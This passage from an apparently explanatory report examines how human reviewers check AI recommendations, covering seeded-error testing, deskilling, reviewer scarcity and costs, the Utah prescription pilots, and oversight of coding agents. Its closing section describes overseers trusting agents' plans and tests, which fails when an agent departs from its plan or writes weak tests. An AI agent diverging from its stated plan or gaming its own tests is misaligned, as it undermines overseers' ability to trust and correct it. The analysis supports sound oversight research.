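Suppose the bank adds 50 files with wrong recommendations to the 1,000 that Marta reviews in a year, and she rejects 36 of them, a catch rate of 72 per cent. Jonas, who overrides 2 per cent of files regardless of their content, would catch about one of the 50.

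The bank can also use Marta's rate to estimate how many of the software's real errors got past her. Say that adjudication confirms 18 of her other overrides as genuine catches. If she catches real errors as often as seeded ones:

real errors = 18 ÷ 0.72 = 25

So the reviewer missed about seven errors. This estimate is rough, because a reviewer who catches the errors in 36 of 50 seeded files might have a true catch rate of about 58 to 83 per cent, which would mean between 4 and 13 missed errors. With only ten seeded files, catching 7 would be compatible with a true rate of 40 to 89 per cent.

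A catch rate means little on its own, because an officer who rejected every file would score 100 per cent. Ghanem therefore includes matched files without errors to identify reviewers who reject everything.

The seeded errors must also resemble real ones. If the bank's staff invent mistakes such as an extra zero on a salary, Marta may catch nearly all of them and still miss real errors involving severance agreements. Ghanem's test sets combine planted mistakes with some the machine has made in the past, to identify reviewers who miss the same errors as the machine.

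Seeding makes mistakes more common in the files a reviewer sees. The software makes a mistake on one file in 40, but with the seeded files added, Marta sees one in every 14. That may keep her alert, which is part of the purpose, but her catch rate may then overstate how well reviewers do in an office that doesn't use seeding.

Reviewers can also game the test. If the bank uses the same files every year, officers will recognise them and warn one another, and a fictitious customer's phone number may reveal that a file is a test. An officer who learns to spot the seeded files could accept the AI's recommendations on the rest without checking them. If bonuses depend on catches, officers may override the AI on any file that looks odd. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets confidential and rotating them to guard against attackers, and the advice applies equally well to officers.

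Seeing errors isn't enough to make people vigilant. The heart-sound participants were given 20 wrong answers in 40 recordings, more than a bank would plant. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, and most didn't notice that anything had changed. Seeded errors probably need prompt feedback, such as a message that the file was a test and that the agreement was on page four.

The method also takes skilled work, because someone has to write convincing files and know the right answer to each. The bank must make sure that no seeded decision takes effect. A hospital would have to be even more careful, since a false scan report mistaken for a real one could lead to treatment.

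Ghanem also proposes comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate, arguing that someone who never overrides a machine with known errors isn't really reviewing. This comparison is fair over 1,000 files but can mislead over 20. Software that is 95 per cent accurate has a better than one in three chance of making no mistakes in 20 files, in which case a perfect reviewer would override nothing.

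### Practice without the machine

A reviewer can judge independently only if they can still do the task alone. Ghanem makes this a condition of useful review, and wants organisations to schedule regular unaided practice and measure how many deliberately planted errors people catch without the AI's help. A reviewer might, for example, spend one morning a week working on files with the software switched off.

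The reasoning comes from Bainbridge's account of plant operators, who lost their skill because they watched the plant instead of running it. The trial evidence is indirect. Jain and colleagues' participants became more accurate as they practised, but they were beginners, some had practised with AI help, and the better ones may have been more likely to return. This is some evidence that practice builds skill in a new task, but very little evidence that a few hours of practice a week would preserve an expert's skill.

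Practising on live cases leads to more wrong decisions when the software is more accurate than the reviewer. If Nadia decides 500 files alone at 90 per cent accuracy, and the software would have got 95 per cent right, customers receive about 25 extra wrong decisions. The bank can avoid this by using old files whose outcomes it already knows. She would then learn at once whether she was right, whereas with live lending decisions she may not find out for years.

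Reviewers who judge each case before seeing the AI's recommendation also get regular practice at working unaided. Schlicker and colleagues suggest this might preserve diagnostic skill even where it doesn't improve the diagnosis. If so, short trials would miss its main benefit.

### Who the reviewer answers to

A reviewer who can see that a recommendation is wrong may still approve it to please a manager. The remedy is to separate reviewers from people who gain when recommendations are approved. At the bank, Marta would report to the risk department, and her bonus wouldn't depend on how many loans the sales department closed.

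Ghanem requires reviewers to be separate from the team that builds or runs the AI, and would check this by examining reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest. He also wants a named owner, separate from that team, who decides what the system is for and answers for its results. This separation protects a reviewer's freedom to disagree but doesn't make the judgement itself independent.

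AI companies have begun to let outsiders do some of this work. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested some made by Anthropic and OpenAI.

METR's staff are closer to auditors than to reviewers of individual recommendations, but they have the relevant kind of independence because they work for an organisation that doesn't sell the models. Bank examiners are independent in a similar way, but they have legal powers and banks can't turn them away, whereas METR relies on the companies to give it access.

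Separation also deprives reviewers of knowledge. The people who build a system know where it tends to fail, and a reviewer kept apart from them has to find this out some other way.

### What has trial evidence behind it

Researchers have run controlled experiments on having reviewers judge before seeing the AI's recommendation, showing them evidence without a verdict, and giving them warnings. Support for the other methods comes from reasoning, older research into automation, and examples of what went wrong without them. Ghanem reports no new experiment and presents his framework's central claims as hypotheses, including the claim that a reviewer's errors resemble the machine's more closely when the reviewer sees its verdict first.

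| Method | What it protects | Support | What an organisation can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Procedural independence of the first verdict | Trials with mixed results | Share of decisions with a recorded first verdict, and how often it differs from the machine's |
| Evidence without a verdict | Procedural independence and evidence responsiveness | One good set of experiments, in which the benefit faded with practice | Accuracy when the machine is wrong |
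| Warnings | Evidence responsiveness, slightly | Experiments with small or no benefits | Accuracy when the machine is wrong |
| Seeded errors | Vigilance, and knowledge of whether the other methods work | Argument | Catch rate, and false objections |
| Unaided practice | The skill that unaided judgement needs | Argument and indirect evidence | Catch rate without the machine |
| Separate reporting lines | Freedom to disagree | Argument and past failures | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |

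The trials of judging first all measured only whether people's final answers improved after they saw the machine's, but an independent first verdict may be more useful to someone other than the person who gave it. Nadia's verdicts helped the bank because a third officer settled her disagreements with the software, and she had no chance to change her verdicts to match the software's. A trial of that arrangement would compare reviewers who can revise their first verdict with reviewers who cannot, and count the errors left after adjudication.

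## Why experienced judgement is scarce

Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's recommendation won't help a reviewer who can't tell a good loan from a bad one. Telling them apart in unusual cases generally requires experienced judgement, which people build through years of practice with feedback on results. AI now does some of the work that used to provide this practice.

### How people learn to judge

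Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition. Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often settled on a good plan without comparing it with any other. Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after the training school reported that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

Kahneman and Klein worked together for several years expecting to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The work must be regular enough to offer reliable cues to what will happen, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

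Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and found a set of warning signs. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

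Practice doesn't improve judgement where the work has no regular patterns to learn. Experienced political experts' long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. A bank can make the same mistake if it refuses credit to a struggling business and then takes the resulting bankruptcy as proof that it was right.

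Kahneman and Klein say algorithms should replace human judgement in personal lending. Few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak, so an officer can handle loans for decades without learning to predict defaults well. The same officer can still be good at judging whether a severance payment will cover ten months without a salary, which is much easier to learn. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor, for example, may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices but much less skilled at spotting fraud.

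Reviewers of AI recommendations get little feedback on the cases they most need to learn from, because those cases are rare. Marta's software makes 25 mistakes in the 1,000 files she reads each year. Suppose a fifth of these mistakes involve income the system has no field for, and a reviewer needs about 30 examples to learn to spot such cases reliably. Marta would see five a year and need six years. If the software improved to five mistakes a year, she would see one such case a year and need 30 years.

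The first condition is also in doubt in AI laboratories. A person who reviews the work of AI agents may learn over several months how one model tends to go wrong, but the company then replaces it with another that may go wrong differently. AI agents that work unsupervised for hours are so new that nobody has been checking them for ten years.

### Years served and proven skill

Organisations often judge whether someone has this skill by length of service, since it is easy to look up. But years on the job show only that a person had time to learn, not that the work was regular enough to learn from or that anyone reported the results. People with the same experience also differ in talent. Klein's colleagues often identified experts by asking fellow professionals, who could tell the highly competent from the mediocre even when their experience was the same.

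Confidence is also a poor guide to skill. Kahneman and Klein found that people cannot reliably tell whether their own intuition comes from skill or from a mental shortcut, and that weak but consistent evidence tends to make people overconfident. They do credit true experts with recognising when a case is unusual and needs slower thought. A bank could test for this ability by giving officers old files with known outcomes, including some unusual ones, and seeing which they stop to investigate.

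Age is an even cruder measure than years of service, but a recent finding has made it popular. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2025) note in *Humans peak in midlife* that fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, peaks near age 20, but careers tend to peak between 55 and 60. They suggest that other abilities make up for the decline in fluid intelligence. Gignac (2025) goes further in *Worried about turning 60?* and says that people in their late fifties may be at their best for complex problem-solving and leadership.

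To test the idea, the two psychologists combined 16 traits into one index. The traits include reasoning, memory span, processing speed, knowledge, emotional intelligence, financial literacy, moral reasoning, resistance to the sunk-cost bias (persisting with something because of what has already been spent on it) and the "big five" personality traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity, the psychologists took the age trends from ten published studies, put them on a common scale and weighted each trait by its importance in real life. The index peaked at about age 55 to 60.

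The weights matter because some traits rise with age while others fall. Suppose that between 25 and 57 the average person loses ten points of reasoning and gains ten points of emotional intelligence. The index stays the same if the two are weighted equally, falls if reasoning counts double, and rises if emotional intelligence counts double. Gignac and Zajenkowski tried two sets of weights, one of which weighted intelligence and core personality traits more heavily, and found a peak in late midlife with both, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of weights.

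It assumes that strength in one trait makes up for weakness in another. That may be reasonable for life in general, but good moral reasoning won't help a reviewer who can't follow the accounts. Agreeableness may even be a drawback in someone whose job is to object.

The data also mostly compare people of different ages at one point in time, as PsyPost's *When do humans reach their psychological peak?* points out, so some of the differences may reflect generation rather than age. Most of the people came from Western, industrialised countries, and none of the 16 traits measures how well anyone oversees an AI system. The finding is a reason not to rule out reviewers in their late fifties, but it doesn't justify a bank preferring an untested 57-year-old to a 35-year-old with a good record.

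### Fewer places to start

People with twenty years' experience started out being paid to do simple work. In the United States, young people's employment has fallen in the kinds of work that AI can do.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes wages for American employers, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There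 is no comparable gap among older workers.

Employers reduced young people's employment mostly by hiring fewer of them rather than by dismissing existing workers. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Young people's employment held steady or grew in occupations where people mainly use AI to help them work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. Other economists have blamed rising interest rates, remote work and the end of a pandemic hiring boom, and the team tested several of these explanations. Each row of the next table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

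| What the economists held constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | Yes |
| Remote work | 15 points | Yes |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points | Borderline |
| All three | 8 points | No |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, as the same team had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Education explains about half, but this is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have harmed recent graduates' schooling, which would have nothing to do with AI. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case holding education constant removes part of AI's effect.

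The timing of the decline is also difficult to interpret. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise and were complete by late 2022. The remaining 17 came afterwards, which fits AI better than a return to normal, though it doesn't rule out other lasting changes.

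National data give weaker support. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs, so the national decline may be much smaller than the headline figure.

A second study looks more directly at the use of AI by comparing firms. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, updated May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger used the online résumés of 65 million Americans. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters followed the same path as at other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell by about 9 per cent relative to the others within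 six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. The main cause of the junior decline was again slower hiring.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that, after 2023, firms that had adopted AI became less likely to list tasks that AI can do in their advertisements for junior posts. They found little sign that juniors were given more senior work instead, which would have been excellent training.

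The decline in early-career employment came surprisingly fast for a new technology. Hosseini and Lichtinger think firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, and note that hiring could recover if those firms overestimated AI. They also can't identify firms whose staff use AI without an official project. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment has also declined, but the firms that adopted AI mostly reorganised their work instead of cutting staff.

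Both American studies are about beginners in general, and neither follows people into jobs as reviewers. They support the worry that fewer people are starting to develop experienced judgement, but they don't show how large the shortage of reviewers will be in 2040.

### A lost cohort

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model what a hiring freeze does to the later supply of experienced staff. In their model, juniors learn by doing tasks, and each year some of them become seniors:

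seniors next year = seniors who stay + juniors who stay and have learned enough

Suppose a bank has 100 senior analysts and 10 leave each year. Each year, 20 per cent of its juniors leave and 10 per cent of those who stay qualify as seniors. To replace the 10 seniors who leave, the bank needs 125 juniors, because 125 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 10. This is the usual pyramid, with more juniors than seniors.

If AI makes everyone more productive, the bank needs fewer people for the same work. It already has its seniors, so it stops hiring juniors. Seniors keep leaving, and with no juniors to replace them, their number falls from 100 to 73 in three years. The bank then needs people again and hires a large group of juniors. They later become a large group of seniors, and the cycle can repeat. Friebel and colleagues call people who look for their first job during a hiring freeze a "lost cohort". The next cohort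 benefits from the shortage the freeze created.

In the long run the bank returns to 125 juniors for every 100 seniors, because that ratio depends only on how fast people learn and leave. Only a change in learning speed alters it permanently. If AI helped juniors qualify twice as fast, the bank would need only about 63 juniors per 100 seniors. Fewer junior posts could therefore mean either that the bank is running out of future experts or that it now trains them more efficiently.

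The model leaves out the cost of firing people and treats learning as a fixed chance per year. It's still useful for showing that a shortage of experience can correct itself, but only over years. A bank that notices in 2030 that it has too few senior analysts can't quickly make up for the training it skipped in 2026, and it may not be able to hire them from competitors if those banks also stopped training analysts.

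### Losing a skill

Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it, could reduce the supply of experienced judgement even if hiring recovered. In 1983, Bainbridge predicted it for plant operators. By October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* had found only one study with direct evidence of it among clinicians.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one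 in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop of six percentage points would be serious, because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. But nobody assigned the clinics at random to have the tool, so another change at the same time may explain the drop. Poland suspended its national bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, among other things, but had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

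Another figure from Budzyń and colleagues makes it less likely that loss of skill is the whole explanation. With the tool switched on, the clinics found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the 28.4 per cent they had found before it arrived, although after adjustment this difference could be chance. Such tools usually raise detection. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without the tool. The researchers instead suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors working without it had already got worse.

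Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. Lost attention would harm patients just as much as lost skill, but a doctor can recover it faster.

A newer trial in Norway fits this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

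| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about equally well throughout. The less experienced doctors improved with AI but ended up where they had started, after adjustment for differences between patients. So the trial found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary.

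The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a small lasting loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and doctors estimated the size of growths by eye. Six doctors did worse at the end than at the start, and five did better. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring, found that after their hospital introduced AI, doctors kept up their detection rates when working without it. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

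Colonoscopy is a visual task, so these results don't show whether a loan analyst who has read only AI summaries for five years could still work through a difficult file.

### Never learning it

An experienced doctor who relies on AI already has a skill to fall back on, but a beginner may never acquire one. In Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) they had never used. Half had an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

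Programmers who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average, and those who had worked without it scored 67 per cent. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. This is worrying because people who review AI-written code need that skill. The programmers who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which may be how they learned.

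Participants who had the assistant write the code or fix their errors tended to score badly. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, did much better. But the participants chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the groups would still differ after a year of using the library at work.

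Friebel and colleagues cite a similar result from education. Bastani and colleagues found that students with unrestricted access to AI did better while they had it, but worse in exams once they lost it.

### How sensible choices could erode shared knowledge

A programmer who lets AI write the code may be making a good decision. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how such decisions, when many people make them, could leave everyone worse off.

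In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge that a whole community shares, such as how severance agreements work, and specific knowledge of the case at hand, such as what this customer's agreement says. Each makes the other more useful. People gain specific knowledge through effort, and the same effort adds a little to the general knowledge that others can use. A loan officer who works through an unusual agreement makes a better decision on that loan and can also tell colleagues what to look for.

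AI gives people advice about the specific case, so they need less effort to decide well. Suppose an hour's investigation costs a bank officer the equivalent of €50 in time and trouble. Without AI, the hour improves the officer's own decision by €60, so the officer investigates, and colleagues gain another €25 from it on later cases. With a good AI recommendation already on the screen, the hour improves the decision by only €35, so the officer sensibly skips it. But with the €25 gain to colleagues, the hour would still have been worth €60 to the bank, more than it cost.

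General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and people now add less to it. With less general knowledge, an hour of investigation produces less insight, so people investigate even less. If AI advice is accurate enough, and people reduce their effort sharply enough in response, general knowledge eventually disappears, although everyone still receives good advice about their own case.

In the model, more accurate AI helps at first, but past a certain point it can make people worse off in the long run, because the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice. The model also implies that better ways to collect and share what people learn always help. At a bank, that might mean a searchable record of unusual files and how each one turned out.

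The model isn't based on data, so it can't be used to tell whether any profession is near the point of collapse. It also assumes that general knowledge comes from human effort, which is reasonable for what a bank's staff know about their customers but not for fields where AI systems make discoveries themselves. If AI systems could study how each loan turned out and publish what they learned, the officer's missing hour would matter less. But the bank would then depend on the same systems for both the recommendation and the knowledge needed to check it.

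### Reasons the shortage may ease

AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI did better on later quality measures than those who learned without it, though the study included only six doctors. In the Bastani experiment, a version of the AI that gave students hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm to their learning.

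AI could help most with feedback, because a trainee would no longer have to wait for rare cases to turn up. Marta needed six years to see 30 files with unrecorded income. A training program could find 30 in the bank's archives and show them to her, with their outcomes, in a week. Even knowledge that experts can't put into words can sometimes be taught. Researchers turned the nurses' warning signs into a course for new nurses, which hospitals used widely. But archives contain only the failures that somebody noticed, and files about past mistakes won't prepare anyone for a new model's mistakes.

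Some skills may also not be worth saving. Hardly anyone minds that bank clerks can no longer add long columns in their heads. If doctors will always have an AI tool during a colonoscopy, their detection rate with the tool matters more to patients than their rate without it. The unaided skill is worth keeping where the tool may fail or be unavailable, or where people need the skill to notice its errors. In lending, Kahneman and Klein would probably give up the loan officer's general sense of who will repay but keep the ability to recognise an unusual file. They thought algorithms still need human supervision, partly to notice when conditions change.

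Demand for reviewers could fall because a more accurate machine leaves fewer errors to catch, but organisations also tend to use a better machine for more decisions. Software that is 95 per cent accurate makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. If its accuracy rises to 99 per cent and a bank uses it for 100,000 decisions, it makes 1,000. The remaining mistakes will probably be harder to spot, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. The bank might then need fewer but more skilled reviewers per decision, even as it gives beginners fewer chances to develop that skill.

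## What review costs and why organisations buy too little

A bank that finds skilled reviewers still has to decide how many files to give them. It pays for every review, whether or not the file contains a mistake, so reviewing every file makes sense only if the software's mistakes are common or expensive enough.

### When checking everything stops paying

The cost of one review depends on the reviewer's hourly cost *w* and the minutes *t* that an independent reading takes. Its value depends on the software's error rate *e*, the share of those errors the reviewer catches *c*, and the average loss from a missed error *L*:

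cost = *wt* ÷ 60

value = *e* × *c* × *L*

The two are equal when *e* = *wt* ÷ (60*cL*). Below that error rate, reviewing every file loses money.

Suppose the software makes 400 recommendations a day. An independent review takes 12 minutes and a reviewer costs the bank €40 an hour, so each review costs €8. Reviewing all 400 takes ten people and costs €3,200 a day. If the reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors and a missed error costs the bank €500 on average, review breaks even when 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong (8 ÷ (0.8 × 500)).

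Marta's software is wrong on 2.5 per cent of files, which amounts to ten errors a day. The reviewers catch eight of them, saving the bank €4,000, which is €800 more than the reviewers cost. If an update cut the error rate to 1 per cent, they would catch about three errors a day, saving €1,600, but would still cost €3,200.

The catch rate matters as much as the pay. If the reviewers caught only 30 per cent of errors, perhaps because they saw the recommendation first, the break-even rate would rise to 5.3 per cent. A bank could then conclude that review isn't worth the money when the problem is that its reviews are poor.

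Wrong overrides add to the cost. Nadia catches 90 per cent of the software's errors but also overturns one in ten of its correct answers. If each wrong override also costs €500 and her decision is final, reviewing every file saves money only when the software is wrong on nearly 12 per cent of files or more.

### Which files to check

An organisation can review some files rather than all or none. Suppose the error rate is 1 per cent, and 40 of the day's 400 files are large or unusual. Those 40 contain two of the four errors, which cost €800 each. The other 360 contain the other two, which cost €200 each.

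| What the bank reviews each day | Cost of review | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| All 400 files | €3,200 | €400 | €3,600 |
| 40 files at random | €320 | €1,840 | €2,160 |
| The 40 large or unusual files | €320 | €720 | €1,040 |
| Those 40, plus 10 of the rest at random | €400 | €711 | €1,111 |

Review by stakes wins easily. It would still pay if each of the 40 files took 48 minutes instead of 12.

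The bank spends €71 a day on random checks of ordinary files to learn whether it is still safe to leave the other ordinary files unreviewed. These checks catch errors no more cheaply than full review does. Reviewers check ten files a day, or about 200 a month. If a bad update raised the error rate on ordinary files from about half a per cent to 5 per cent, they would find about eight errors a month instead of one.

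Sorting cases by stakes works only if somebody can tell the stakes in advance. The man with the severance pay may have asked for a small loan, and an empty income field makes a refusal look routine, so his file would probably be among the 350 that nobody reads.

The bank's €500 also leaves out what a mistake costs the customer. If customers lose another €1,500 per mistake on average, the break-even error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent when everybody's losses are counted. At error rates between those two figures, full review would be worth more than it costs, but the bank would lose money by paying for it. Compensation claims and fines can narrow the gap by moving some of the customer's loss onto the bank, though a customer who doesn't know that the refusal was a mistake won't claim.

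### Prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a pilot, authorised by Utah, in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Physicians check less as the pilot goes on, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

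The third stage resembles the last row of the table, with a random sample to watch the error rate and full attention for cases that show signs of trouble. (A treatment that merely fails to work may show no such sign.)

To move up a stage, the AI must reach 95 per cent agreement with the physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. A hundred patients without a serious event is weak evidence of safety, since the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. After 500 such patients, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. A rate that high may be acceptable for acne, which the company calls well understood and low risk, but not for heart drugs.

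Jonas would expose a weakness in the agreement target. The physicians approve prescriptions that the AI has already written, so a physician who accepted 98 per cent of them without thinking would help the system meet the target. If the physicians wrote their own prescriptions first, 95 per cent agreement would be much stronger evidence that the system prescribes well.

Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month. Suppose a physician's time costs $150 an hour and a review takes five minutes. Two reviews cost $25, about five months of a patient's payments at the lowest price. If one physician reviews a 10 per cent sample instead, the average cost is $1.25 per prescription. If those guesses are roughly right, the company can't afford to stay in the first stage for long, and it has a strong interest in physicians who agree.

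An older Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has an even tighter margin. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and later about 10 per cent at random. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations.

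The physicians therefore objected to about one in eleven of the renewals that the AI would have allowed. Some of their objections may have been wrong, and they were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review. But an agreement rate of 91 per cent would fall short of the target Nolla has to meet, which is a reason to keep physicians checking every case even at a loss.

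### What an expert's hour sells for

AI developers also pay experts to grade and correct their models' output, which gives a rough market price for judgement. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists for this work, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. Its clients pay more, because Mercor takes a fee. The average covers many fields, and scarce specialists cost more.

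At $85 an hour, Doctronic's $4 pays for less than three minutes of a reviewer's time. The break-even error rate rises in proportion to reviewers' pay. If a bank replaced its €40 reviewers with people paid twice as much, its software would have to be wrong twice as often to justify reading everything, unless the new reviewers caught more errors or worked faster.

The market for expert graders also competes with ordinary review for specialists. A doctor who can tell a good diagnosis from a merely plausible one can now do paid hourly work for the AI companies whose products hospital staff must check. Meanwhile, fewer beginners are entering some of the professions that train these specialists.

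### More work than anyone can read

In AI laboratories, the amount of work to review has grown much faster than the number of people who could review it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of coding-agent work for every day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company's November update put the October figure at 5.7 days per researcher. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

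That is about 46 hours of agent activity per researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only on review would have about ten minutes for each hour of activity. Much of this activity needs no reading, but the researchers also have their own work to do.

They can't safely skip reading the agents' work either. In October the agents finished without help 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, though some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The rest failed or needed help, and someone had to notice which tasks those were. In the six months to July, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

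Error rates also differ a great deal by type of work, which should help a laboratory decide where to put its reviewers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but failed at three quarters of complex tasks on the code that runs finished models.

Money is unlikely to limit review of frontier research code. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at customer prices, though it costs OpenAI less. An expert at $85 an hour costs $680 for an eight-hour day. The difficulty is finding reviewers, since most people who could judge this code are already busy running agents.

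On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Many of the proofs came with formal versions that a computer can check, which takes far fewer resources than a week of a mathematician's time. Research code and experiments usually have no version that a computer can check in this way.

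Software firms have responded by changing what people review. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) covers a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang, whose team built the company's advertising product with agents and no human-written code. The team used layers of automated tests, ran agents in sandboxes (sealed-off environments where mistakes do little damage), and had people review proposed changes in batches. Yang warned of low-quality code and unsafe actions by agents, and described engineers as managers of agents.

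A manager who never does the work may lose the ability to judge it. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a study of this that Anthropic ran among its own staff in August 2025, with 132 survey responses and 53 interviews. The engineers, who supervise the company's model, Claude, reported higher productivity but worried about losing skills. Anthropic called this a "paradox of supervision", and Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators. Because the findings are self-reported, they don't measure how much skill the engineers had lost. They also predate agents that can work alone for a day.

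### The person who clicks "approve"

Mitchell and colleagues explain why overseeing an agent is harder than checking a single answer. The person is usually trying to do their own work, but must also grant permissions, judge whether each step is safe and guess at its consequences. To do this properly, they would have to follow the agent's reasoning, plan, choice of tools and exchanges with other agents, all produced faster than anyone can read. They may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan.

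So people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits are reasonable when attention is limited, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or writes a weak test.

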